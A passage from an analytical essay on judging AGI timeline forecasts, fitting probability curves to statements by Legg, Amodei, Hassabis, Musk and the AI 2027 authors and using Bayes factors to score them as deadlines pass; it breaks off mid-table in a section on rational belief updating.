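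Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that company leaders sustain investment with promises too distant and uncertain for anyone to verify now. Altman's sentence fits that description fairly well, whatever his motive, but it still implies a minimum probability for AGI. Any superintelligent system would presumably also count as AGI, so on the strict reading Altman gave AGI at least a 40% chance by the end of 2032.

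### Shane Legg's log-normal forecast

Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, made a much more detailed forecast. In a blog post on the last day of 2011, he gave a log-normal distribution for the arrival of human-level AGI, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing drastic such as a nuclear war intervened. Dwarkesh Patel read the forecast back to him in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a podcast interview from October 2023.

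Under a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. Taking twice as long as the median is then exactly as likely as taking half as long or less, if "twice as long" means at least twice. The curve gives no chance of arrival before the forecast begins, rises to a peak, and has a long tail of late dates. It has two parameters, μ for the centre and σ for the spread, both on the logarithmic scale:

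- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The mode always comes before the median and the median before the mean, because the late tail pulls the mean furthest.

Two of these figures are enough to recover the parameters. If each year stands for its midpoint, Legg's mode is 13.5 years after the end of 2011 and his mean is 16.5 years after it. Dividing the formula for the mean by the formula for the mode cancels μ:

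e^(3σ²/2) = 16.5 / 13.5 = 1.222

So σ² = ⅔ × ln 1.222 = 0.134, and σ = 0.366. Then μ = ln 13.5 + 0.134 = 2.736. The median is e^2.736, or 15.4 years, which falls in mid-2027.

The end of 2026 is 15 years after the forecast, which is (ln 15 − 2.736) / 0.366 = −0.08 σ from the centre of the bell curve. The area below that point is the chance Legg's 2011 forecast implies for AGI by the end of 2026, and it is 47%. If "2025" and "2028" meant the ends of those years, the chance would be 43% and the median would fall in December 2027. Because that choice alone moves the result by four percentage points, a scorer shouldn't report it to a decimal place.

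An older post, Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), offers a check on the fit. Legg wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. When he tried to quantify his beliefs, 2025 turned out to be his mode, and the probability he gave to the 2030s moved his mean to 2028. The mean was later because it included the tail that his single date had left out, not because he had become more pessimistic. He also gave a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. For a log-normal curve with the same mode and mean, starting at the end of 2009, the shortest interval containing 90% of the probability runs from mid-2018 to early 2038. The fit is good, though the late tail is about two years too long.

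People now usually describe the forecast differently. For example, a press item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation said Legg had announced on his blog at the end of 2011 that AGI had a 50–50 chance of arriving by 2028. The post did not give that figure. The fitted curve gives 54% by the start of 2028 and 60% by the end, so the retelling is slightly less optimistic than the original. It also leaves out the shape of the forecast, including Legg's view that 2025 was the most likely year.

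The figure of 50% by 2028 does go back to 2011, though. Answering emailed questions that year, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, again assuming no disasters. The median is close to the blog forecast's, but the spread is much wider, with 32 years between the 10% and 90% dates instead of 15. Even a forecaster who thinks in distributions can give two quite different ones in the same year, which is a good reason not to trust the tails of either too much.

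In the 2023 interview, Legg told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. This is almost exactly what his 2011 curve implied after nearly 12 years had passed without AGI. The curve gave a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, but 23 percentage points of that were for dates before the interview. Removing that 23% and rescaling the rest gives (60 − 23) / (100 − 23), or about 48%.

The event must be identified as carefully as the probability. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that, in a later interview, Legg gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. This is close to the definition of AGI he had given Patel. He said "full AGI", which includes exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.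 Applying the 50% by 2028 to full AGI would therefore place his forecast several years too early.

### Fitting a curve to two points

Most speakers never name a distribution, but some give probabilities for two dates. In 2023, Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* also lists his forecast of 80% within 13 years. Measured from the end of 2023, the two points are 50% at 5 years and 80% at 13 years.

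To fit a log-normal curve, a scorer first looks up how far each probability lies from the centre of a standard bell curve. The distance is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. The spread is the gap between the logarithms of the two waiting times, divided by the gap between these distances:

σ = (ln 13 − ln 5) / (0.84 − 0) = 1.14

The centre is ln 5 because the 5-year point is the median. The curve then gives a probability for any other date, such as 33% by the end of 2026.

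The formula adds details that the speaker never forecast. This curve peaks in the spring of 2025, less than 18 months after the starting point, but Legg didn't give a most likely date in 2023. The peak comes from the choice of a log-normal curve. A log-normal curve also has only one peak, so it would badly misrepresent the forecast of someone who expects AGI either soon or much later.

The late tail is even less certain. Legg's two points leave a 20% probability for the years after 2036 but don't determine how it is spread across those years. All three curves below pass through both points.

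| Curve | By the end of 2050 | By the end of 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 93% | 99% | 0% |
| Log-normal, with 10% kept for "never" | 88% | 90% | 10% |
| By the end of 2036 or not at all | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Two forecasters can give the same probabilities of AGI by 2028 and by 2036 and still differ greatly about the rest of the century. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as expecting human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", but with a long tail. A scorer who recorded only "a decade" would leave out the tail, which is the chance that it takes much longer.

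An ordinary log-normal curve eventually reaches 100%, which leaves no probability that AGI never arrives. The scorer therefore has to choose a probability for "never", say 10%, and fit the curve to the remaining 90%. To match Legg's probabilities of 50% at 5 years and 80% at 13 years, that curve must reach 56% (50/90) at 5 years and 89% (80/90) at 13 years.

AGI might never arrive because of a catastrophe, a lasting ban or a technical obstacle that nobody overcomes. The speaker's definition might also be too vague for people ever to agree that a system has met it. Legg's 2011 forecast set catastrophes aside, and any forecast with a mean date has to exclude "never". A scorer who sees a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2028 should lower the 60% on Legg's curve to 57%.

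Ignoring the chance that AGI never arrives can also shift the median. Suppose an executive says "50% by 2028" while assuming, without saying so, that AGI will arrive some day, but would give a 20% chance, if asked, that it won't. The overall chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. With the spread fitted to Legg's two points, the overall median moves from the end of 2028 to early 2031.

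How much probability to keep for "never" is a matter of judgement. A framework that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2021 had a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which left about 80% for later or never. That estimate was based on historical analogies and deliberately excluded what AI research had achieved, so it is a poor guide to the odds in 2026. For a company head who sounds sure that AGI is coming, keeping 2% for "never" on the strict reading and 15% on the generous one seems reasonable.

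### The most likely year in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research, passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027.

*Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten the day the scenario came out, reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and because changing it "would be annoying". Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that events had about a 20% chance of moving that fast or faster.

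The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a later post from the group behind the scenario, reports that in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In August 2026, Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that basically the whole team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the misreading matters. The estimate assumes that each forecast treated the time from April 2025 to the predicted event as log-normal, with its mode in mid-2027 and its median in the middle of the stated year. Measured from April 2025, the ratio of median to mode is e^(σ²), so we can solve for σ and then calculate the probability that the event happens by any given date.

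| Reading | σ | Chance of AGI by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, median 2028 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Lifland, median 2031 | 1.01 | 21% |
| A reader who takes 2027 as the median | – | Over 50% |

The log-normal shape is an assumption, and Lifland's mode may not have been exactly 2027, but the 21% fits the launch post's description well. Reading the title as a median overstates Kokotajlo's probability by more than ten points and more than doubles Lifland's. It would also count their forecasts as failed if 2027 passed without AGI, although Kokotajlo had given that outcome about 61% and Lifland about 79%.

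The misreading also distorts comparisons over time. AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old modal year with a new median, which overstated how much the authors' views had changed.

The authors were open about all this, but the title AI 2027 still invites readers to mistake the most likely year for the median. The most likely year is a reasonable setting for a detailed story, which has to happen on some date, and Lifland described a trade-off between making a scenario likely and making it specific enough to examine. But that year is a poor summary of a forecast with a long tail, and most people who see a year in a title will never look for the median.

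Company heads rarely explain which kind of date they mean. When one says only "my best guess is 2028," a scorer should treat 2028 as a mode under the generous reading and as a median under the strict one.

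## What could count against a wide or two-peaked forecast

Since October 2024, Amodei has repeatedly predicted when powerful AI, his more demanding version of AGI, will arrive. His wording has varied so much that its failure to arrive by a given year could falsify one of his statements but not another. In the earliest and loosest statement, he wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. At Davos in January 2025, he told the Wall Street Journal that AI could surpass people in almost everything within two to three years. Windows Central quoted his hedge that it might come later than 2027 but not "a whole bunch longer". The same month, The Decoder reported, he called himself "relatively confident" about the next two or three years.

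In a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, published by Anthropic, Amodei set an outer limit, giving the date as "possibly" 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". On 6 March, in a submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the same document, the company wrote with no hedge that such AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends on 20 January 2029. In a web post about the submission, Anthropic replaced "could" with "we expect", narrowed the window to late 2026 or early 2027, and credited the date to Amodei's 2024 essay, where he had been much less definite.

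In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or "considerably further out". He gave it a "decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported this as a strong belief that "we will face" it within a year or two. At Davos that month, according to Fortune (2026), he predicted "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, but that is only part of what he means by powerful AI. A few weeks later he gave numbers in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive within ten years, called his hunch of one to two years "more like a 50/50 thing", and extended that hunch to perhaps three.

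| Statement | If 2027 ends without powerful AI | If 2030 ends without it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: as early as 2026, or much longer | No conflict | No conflict |
| January 2025: two to three years, perhaps a little longer | Almost a miss (the third year ends in January 2028) | A clear miss |
| February 2025: almost certainly by 2030 | No conflict | A clear miss |
| March 2025, submission: "will be built during this Administration" | No conflict | False since January 2029 |
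| March 2025, web post: "we expect" it by early 2027 | A miss | A miss |
| January 2026: decent chance in one to two years, very strong chance in the next few | Slight evidence against | Strong evidence against |
| Early 2026: 50% in three years, 90% in ten | Slight evidence against | Moderate evidence against |

Only the sentence about the administration could turn out flatly false. The "We expect" forecast is weaker, because it allowed a 45% chance of a miss on a generous reading of "expect" and a 15% chance on a strict one. The numbers from the interview are weaker still. A log-normal curve through 50% at three years and 90% at ten gives a 69% chance of no powerful AI by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance of none by the end of 2030. That is far less confident about 2030 than "almost certainly" had been a year earlier. Amodei sounded surer at other points in the interview, so the curve is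 only a rough guide to what he believes.

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 post by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed a test for Anthropic's March 2025 prediction. The researcher took the wording to mean about a 50% chance, and took "early 2027" to end, at the most charitable, in June. The prediction fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously cannot automate AI research, the remote part of research in most sciences, or most remote office jobs. The researcher gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

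### Why some forecasts have two peaks

Legg's 2011 curve has one peak. A forecast has two peaks when the forecaster is unsure which of two views is right and the views imply very different dates. For example, a forecaster may think current methods will either reach AGI within a few years or prove to lack something essential, in which case AGI has to wait for an idea nobody has had yet. Both views have serious supporters. Fortune contrasted the confidence of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders with the view that AI needs a completely different approach.

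War could also give a forecast two peaks. Amodei told Patel he stopped at 90% because he set aside about 5% for shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the factories making AI chips, and another 5% for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Either problem could delay powerful AI by a decade, so even his forecast has a small later peak.

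Mixing two accounts isn't enough to produce a gap between the peaks, though. If both imply wide ranges, the ranges overlap and the years in the middle still get substantial probability. A forecaster who gives the early 2030s almost no probability needs a reason to think AGI is *less* likely to arrive then than before or after.

The writer Benjamin Todd offered such a reason in 2025. He argued that AI improves because companies add computing power and because a growing research staff finds better algorithms. He expected both inputs to keep growing several-fold every few years until 2028, and perhaps 2032, but thought neither could grow that fast for much longer. Since AGI is most likely to arrive while the inputs are growing fastest, it either comes by around 2030 or becomes much less likely in any given year after that. Todd put the two outcomes at roughly 50:50, though he said his figure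 ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the day. He also allowed for cases in between, such as a gradual slowdown that pushes AGI into the early 2030s.

### Todd's premises in 2026

Todd's premise that more computing and research bring steady progress has held up well. One of his measures, from the AI testing group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. He put this at 30 minutes at the end of 2024 and projected six hours by the end of 2026, which implies about 1.7 hours at the end of 2025 if growth is steady. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei cited METR's figure of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, his company's newest model. This faster progress supports forecasts of early AGI, but it also counts slightly against Todd's premise, because computing had grown at about the rate he expected, so something else must have helped.

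The growth in computing has continued too. Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that the figure was rising about threefold a year, which matches Todd's rate. At that rate it would reach about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. He worked these figures out in his head, and only the one for 2026 describes construction already under way.

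His numbers are strong evidence that the growth must slow soon after 2030. Two more years of tripling after 2029 would bring the figure to 2,700 gigawatts in 2031. The whole United States now uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. At $10 billion a year for each gigawatt, the low end of Amodei's range, 2,700 gigawatts would cost $27 trillion a year, over a fifth of the world's annual output.

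However, Todd may have placed the financial limit too early. He thought a tenfold increase beyond the largest training runs of 2028 would take hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the biggest technology companies earned in annual profit. By early 2026, the four big spenders on AI infrastructure were already spending over $300 billion a year. That money pays for every use of AI rather than one training run, so the comparison is loose, but investors have clearly tolerated more spending than he expected. Careful companies will still limit what they risk. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, but Amodei said he could not buy computing on the assumption that this growth would continue, because the company would go bankrupt if he committed to $1 trillion a year and revenue reached only $800 billion.

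The premise about research staff has held up least well. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and two more tenfold increases at that pace would bring it to 300,000 by 2033. Nobody expects that many qualified people to exist. But Todd made an exception to this limit for AI that could do human researchers' work. By January 2026 AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist described Astra as an automated research intern.

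This help increases gradually, which is a problem for an argument that allows only two outcomes. Redwood Research's post estimates that making a company's engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Help on that scale could keep progress going through the early 2030s without causing the runaway acceleration that the earlier peak in Todd's forecast depends on.

The size of the slowdown also matters. The advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 2.5 years. Todd wrote that an equally large advance would take more than 14 years if computing and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year rather than threefold. That looks too long. Growth of 50% a year takes about 2.7 times as long as threefold growth to produce the same increase (ln 3 / ln 1.5), which gives about seven years. His figure fits only if the combined growth of the two inputs falls from about tenfold a year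 to 50%. Either figure would make the early 2030s a poor time to expect AGI, but seven years implies a much milder slowdown than 14.

### Three forecasters and one deadline

Suppose three invented forecasters make predictions at the end of 2026. A's forecast has two peaks, with 50% spread evenly over 2027–2030 and 50% spread evenly over 2036–2065. B gives a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and C gives 10%. A's forecast resembles Todd's, and B's resembles Amodei's statement in Paris. C's is at the edge of what Todd would accept, since he thought anything below 10% before 2030 was clearly overconfident.

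A Bayes factor compares two forecasts by dividing the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave it. A gave a 50% chance that 2030 would end without AGI, B gave 10% and C gave 90%. If 2030 does end without AGI, the factor for A over B is 50/10, or 5, and the factor for C over A is 90/50, or 1.8.

The factor multiplies the reader's starting odds. With a factor of 5, someone who thought A and B equally credible should now favour A by 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Someone who had trusted B four times as much as A should now favour A by 5 to 4. A factor of 1.8 moves an evenly divided reader to only 64% for C.

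If B and C also spread their probability evenly over the four years, the evidence builds up like this.

| No AGI by the end of | A gave this | B gave this | C gave this | A over B | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 87.5% | 77.5% | 97.5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2028 | 75% | 55% | 95% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2029 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 92.5% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2030 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 5 | 1.8 |

Most of the evidence against B comes in the final year. A critic who declares B discredited at the end of 2028 is far too early, because B gave better than even odds that AGI would not arrive by then.

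If AGI does arrive by the end of 2030, the factors reverse, so B beats A by a factor of 1.8 and A beats C by a factor of 5. A therefore loses to whichever rival was right, but by a factor of only 1.8. The same calculation works for real forecasts. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by mid-2027, the Redwood researcher's 6% forecast beats a 50% forecast by a factor of 94/50, or about 1.9. If it does arrive, the 50% forecast wins by a factor of 50/6, or about 8.

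Forecast A is easiest to refute between its two peaks. It gives no probability to 2031–2035, so AGI in 2033 would refute it, however much readers had trusted it before. If AGI didn't arrive in those five years, A would gain a little on C. For example, if C spread its remaining 90% evenly over 2031–2075, at two percentage points a year, its lead over A would shrink from a factor of 1.8 to 1.6 by the end of 2035.

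Todd's argument supports a lower probability of AGI in 2031–2035, but not one as low as A's. If AGI hasn't come before 2030, A's chance of it in that year is 12.5/62.5, or 20%. If that yearly chance falls in proportion to the pace of progress, a slowdown by a factor of 2.7 cuts it to about 7%, which puts about 16 percentage points on 2031–2035. Even Todd's 14-year figure would leave about 8 points there. With the 2.7-fold slowdown, A would give 2033 about 3%, against C's 2%, so AGI in that year would count slightly in favor of A. A two-peaked forecast should give some probability to the years between the peaks, because arguments about power supply can't rule out AGI in those years with certainty.

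### What it takes to refute a probability

Critics often use "unfalsifiable" to describe several different faults in forecasts like these. "As early as 2026, or much longer" cannot be false, because every arrival date from 2026 onwards fits it. "90% by the end of 2030" would become much less credible if AGI hadn't arrived by then, but it would not be proved wrong. "AGI will arrive by 2065" could be proved false, but not for almost 40 years. Amodei's 90% within ten years has two of these faults, because a miss can't be confirmed until 2036 and would not prove the forecast wrong, since it left a 10% chance of a miss.

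The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule out some possible observations, so that it could be shown to be false. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, he acknowledged that probability statements create a serious difficulty for this view. The claim that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads doesn't rule out any finite series of tosses. Even twenty heads in a row can happen, with a chance of about one in a million. Popper's solution was a methodological rule that scientists should treat a sufficiently improbable result as though the theory had ruled it out, provided they can reproduce the result.

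That works for coins, which anyone can toss again, but AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can reproduce a surprising date. The rule also needs a threshold. If there were no AGI in 2030, a threshold of one in 20 would reject the forecast of someone who had said 97%, but not B's. It seems odd to treat the two forecasters so differently when both were confident and wrong.

Bayesians ask how far the evidence should shift belief from one forecast to another, rather than whether it refutes either one. They need no threshold, and a single event can count. But the verdict is always relative. C's win over A doesn't show that C is any good, because a fourth forecaster might have beaten both. Readers who start from different odds will also end at different odds, although they should agree on the factor by which the evidence changes those odds. The method also requires numbers, so it can't be applied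 to "much longer" until somebody turns the phrase into a probability distribution.

### Evasion or honest ignorance

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this kind of vagueness helps the people who promote a technology. A broad promise attracts investors who want different things from it, and its promoters can redefine it after a disappointment. Promoters of something narrow and well defined, such as insulin, have a much harder time recovering from failure. On this view, a company head who says "2026, or much later" benefits from the excitement about the early date without the risk of being wrong.

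The reply is that nobody knows when AGI will come, and a forecaster who is unsure should say so. If A is torn between two accounts of the world, a narrower range would misreport what A believes. It would be wrong to praise B for courage and accuse A of evasion when A describes the evidence more honestly.

The reply seems right about width but wrong about vagueness. A's forecast is very wide, but either B or C will outscore A whatever happens by 2030, and A's forecast could be refuted in the years between. Amodei's October 2024 statement was about as wide, but nothing could count against it because it gave no probabilities. To his credit, he gave some when Patel pressed him.

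A scorer can also check which end of a range a speaker relies on, and when. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic used the unqualified "will be built during this Administration" to argue for urgent action, but used "could" in the sentence that gave a date. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he did not intend to convey "certainty or even likelihood", but some paragraphs later he gave powerful AI a "very strong chance" in the next few years. He may have meant the disclaimer mainly for the dangers he went on to describe. Either way, a scorer should hold him to the specific claim, because otherwise a forecaster could excuse any wrong prediction in an essay with one disclaimer near the start.

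A conditional can also protect a forecast from being proved wrong. Amodei wrote that if the exponential growth in AI's abilities continues, AI "cannot possibly" be more than a few years from surpassing people at essentially everything. If those years pass without powerful AI, a defender can say that the exponential must have stopped. The claim becomes testable once the speaker names a separate measure of the exponential, such as METR's task length, and says how fast it has to grow.

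### Asking for earlier steps

The date alone is a slow test of A. If 2027 ends without AGI, 37.5 of the remaining 87.5 percentage points are still in A's near peak, so A's probability of AGI by 2030 falls only from 50% to 43%. A reader who can't wait until 2030 can ask the forecaster for earlier events that are likely on one account and unlikely on the other.

Suppose A also names a step that could happen by the end of 2027, and gives it an 80% chance if the near account is right and 20% if the late one is. The step happening would favor the near account by a Bayes factor of 4, and its not happening would favor the late account by the same factor. If the step happens and AGI has not yet arrived, A should move to 75% for AGI by 2030. If it doesn't happen, A should drop to 16%. The outcome of a well-chosen step like this should change A's forecast far more than a year of waiting would.

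High scores on well-defined tests would be a poor step for distinguishing Todd's two accounts, because he accepts, even when arguing for slow progress, that AI will keep getting better at clear, self-contained tasks. The trouble he predicts in that argument is with long, messy work that has unclear goals and is hard to check. A better step would be AI completing most of a random sample of month-long projects of that kind, as judged by outside experts.

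Redwood Research's post shows how to do this when the forecaster has supplied almost no intermediate steps. Amodei's earlier prediction was about the share of code that AI would write, which is a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. So the post works backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 by compressing the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its length.

| Date | What powerful AI by March 2027 would require |
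|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and completes most one-day tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; most tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |

The researcher's own forecast for December 2026 was a speed-up of about 1.75 times and tasks of nearly a day, roughly what the table requires for March. The two forecasts therefore diverge well before the deadline. The researcher also said in advance that if the June steps came true, the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise from 6% to perhaps 15%, which implies a Bayes factor of about 2.8. It would rise no further because the researcher thought one to four years might pass between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI.

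Anthropic never agreed to these steps, so missing one would count against the researcher's reconstruction as well as the company's forecast. Outsiders can't easily measure how much faster a company's engineers work. The researcher suggests halving METR's published task lengths to estimate what AI can do on a company's internal tasks, but admits the conversion is a guess. The steps also assume fairly smooth progress. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough can keep the same date even if every step is missed, and should have to state that expectation at the start.

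The late peak also needs testing, and the reasons behind it are easier to check than its date. Todd expects the growth of computing to slow between about 2028 and 2032 unless AI itself removes the limits. If computing is still tripling every year in 2033 and AGI has not arrived, A's dates could still be right, but the argument for giving 2034 and 2035 little or no probability will have failed. A should then move probability into those years without waiting to see whether AGI arrives in one of them.

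## Judging predictions whose dates change

Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something new, so a changed date is not a fault in itself. It is a fault if the forecaster could have predicted the direction of the change, or if the change is too large or too small for the evidence. Both faults are harder to check than they sound, partly because a forecast such as "in five years" moves to a later date each time the speaker repeats it.

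### From "years away" to calendar dates

In January 2025, Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away, which meant January 2028 to January 2030. In October 2026, he told Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal that it was two to three years away, in an interview that InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) links to. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) converted that into 2028 or 2029. The new range falls entirely within the old one, yet Hunt's headline was that Hassabis was cutting his timeline.

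The headline was right, because Hunt was comparing October with remarks from earlier in 2026.

| When Hassabis spoke | What he said | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
| June 2026 | "Around 2030, plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

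The middle of his range moved more than a year earlier between June and October. But it had moved about a year and a half later between January 2025 and June 2026. That change made no headlines, probably because his usual phrase was still "three to five years," even though repeating the same number of years moves the predicted date a month later every month.

Secondhand accounts make the sequence harder to follow. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports the June remark, made at Stanford's business school, as three to five years with an error of at most one year. Taken literally, that range runs from mid-2028 to mid-2032, twice as wide as the one in the transcript. 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) reports that Hassabis long said at least five to ten years and shortened this to three to five only in early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what he said in January 2025.

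A speaker can also bring a date forward by adopting a weaker definition of AGI. Hassabis doesn't seem to have done that. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, in October he still used the term to mean a system with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has also proposed a demanding test, which would give an AI only the science known by 1901 and ask it to derive what Einstein published in 1905.

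His reasons for the change are less clear. 澎湃新闻 lists progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, as one reason, while Hunt says it is unclear what technical progress led to the new estimate. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the change was justified.

### A date that always recedes

If forecasts always put AGI a few years away, that alone doesn't discredit them. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.8ⁿ, which falls to one half at ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1 years. The median forecast therefore stays 3.1 years away for as long as AGI hasn't arrived.

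| No AGI by the end of | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Early 2030 | 59% |
| 2027 | Early 2031 | 49% |
| 2028 | Early 2032 | 36% |
| 2029 | Early 2033 | 20% |

At the end of 2026, this forecaster gives an 80% chance that the median will have slipped by a year at the end of 2027. The forecast is still coherent, because the other 20% is the chance that AGI arrives in 2027, which would raise the probability in the last column to 100%. The average of the two outcomes is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 48.8%, or 59%, the same as the starting figure. A forecaster can therefore expect the median to slip without ignoring a known error, as long as they don't expect the probability of a fixed event to rise or fall on average.

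A coherent forecast can still be wrong. If the 20% yearly chance were correct, the probability of ten years without AGI would be 11%, and of twenty years about 1%. Most forecasters are also unsure of the yearly chance, so each year without AGI should lower their estimate of it. If a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 20% or 5%, the median date starts six years away. After five years without AGI, the probability that the yearly chance is 20% has fallen from 50% to 30%, and the median date is eight and a half years away. If nothing else has changed, the predicted date should move back by more than a year for each year that passes.

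Forecasters on Metaculus moved their date that fast for a while. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that their median date for AGI moved two years later, to 2033, in the year to February 2026. The passage of time alone seems unlikely to explain so large a change, so disappointing news about AI probably contributed.

### When slipping dates do count against a forecaster

Suppose somebody says three years running that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in the coming year, and it never does. If those claims were calibrated, the chance of three misses was 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125. Multiplying doesn't assume that the years are independent, because the speaker made each later claim knowing that the earlier ones had failed. A forecaster who said 20% each year would also see their date slip by a year every year, but they had told listeners that each miss was likely, and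 three in a row had a 51% chance.

Musk's dates are the obvious case to try this on.

| When Musk spoke | What he said | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020, New York Times | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 |
| May 2022, on X | "Surprised" if there is no AGI by 2029 | End of 2029 |
| March 2024, on X | AI "probably" smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 |
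| January 2026, at Davos | AI smarter than any human perhaps in 2026, and "no later than next year" | End of 2027 |

Musk's predicted dates haven't moved steadily later, since the date he gave in 2022 was later than the one he gave in 2024. He also made fewer separate predictions than a list of his quotations suggests. In April 2024, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years". That mostly repeats the March post, so counting both as misses would count the 2025 prediction twice.

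Two of the dates in the table have passed. At Davos, Musk spoke of AI smarter than any human as still to come, so by his own account both predictions missed. He gave no probabilities for them, so the ones used here are assumptions. "Probably" and "I think" count as 55% on a generous reading and 85% on a strict one, as "likely" did earlier. The claims from 2020 and 2024 also count here as predictions of the same event, although "vastly smarter" is a higher bar.

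The 2020 claim should count only for the 3.7 years before Musk replaced it in March 2024. The two claims overlap from then until July 2025, so multiplying their full chances of a miss would count that period twice. Assuming a constant hazard, the strict reading gives a 0.15^(3.7/5), or 25%, chance of reaching March 2024 without such an AI. The 2024 claim then had a 15% chance of missing, so the chance of the whole sequence of misses was about 4%. On the generous reading, the two chances are 56% and 45%, and the combined chance is 25%.

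So Musk looks badly overconfident on the strict reading. The generous reading doesn't settle whether he is, but the Davos statement may. If "no later than next year" means a probability of 80% to 95% and 2027 ends without such an AI, the chance of the whole sequence falls to about 5% on the generous reading and 0.2% on the strict one. If the AI arrives by the end of 2027, his prediction of 2025 will have been off by two years at most.

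### A test for changes of mind

Some forecasters move their dates back and forth, and a reader may suspect that they are reacting to noise. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test for this that doesn't require judging what the evidence meant.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, so a change from 36% to 20% contributes 0.16², or about 0.026. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates rationally, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People should change their minds because they have learned something, and learning should on average make them more certain.

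For example, at the end of 2026, the forecaster with the constant 20% hazard gives a 36% probability of AGI by the end of 2028, so the uncertainty is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304.

| What happens | Chance | Successive forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
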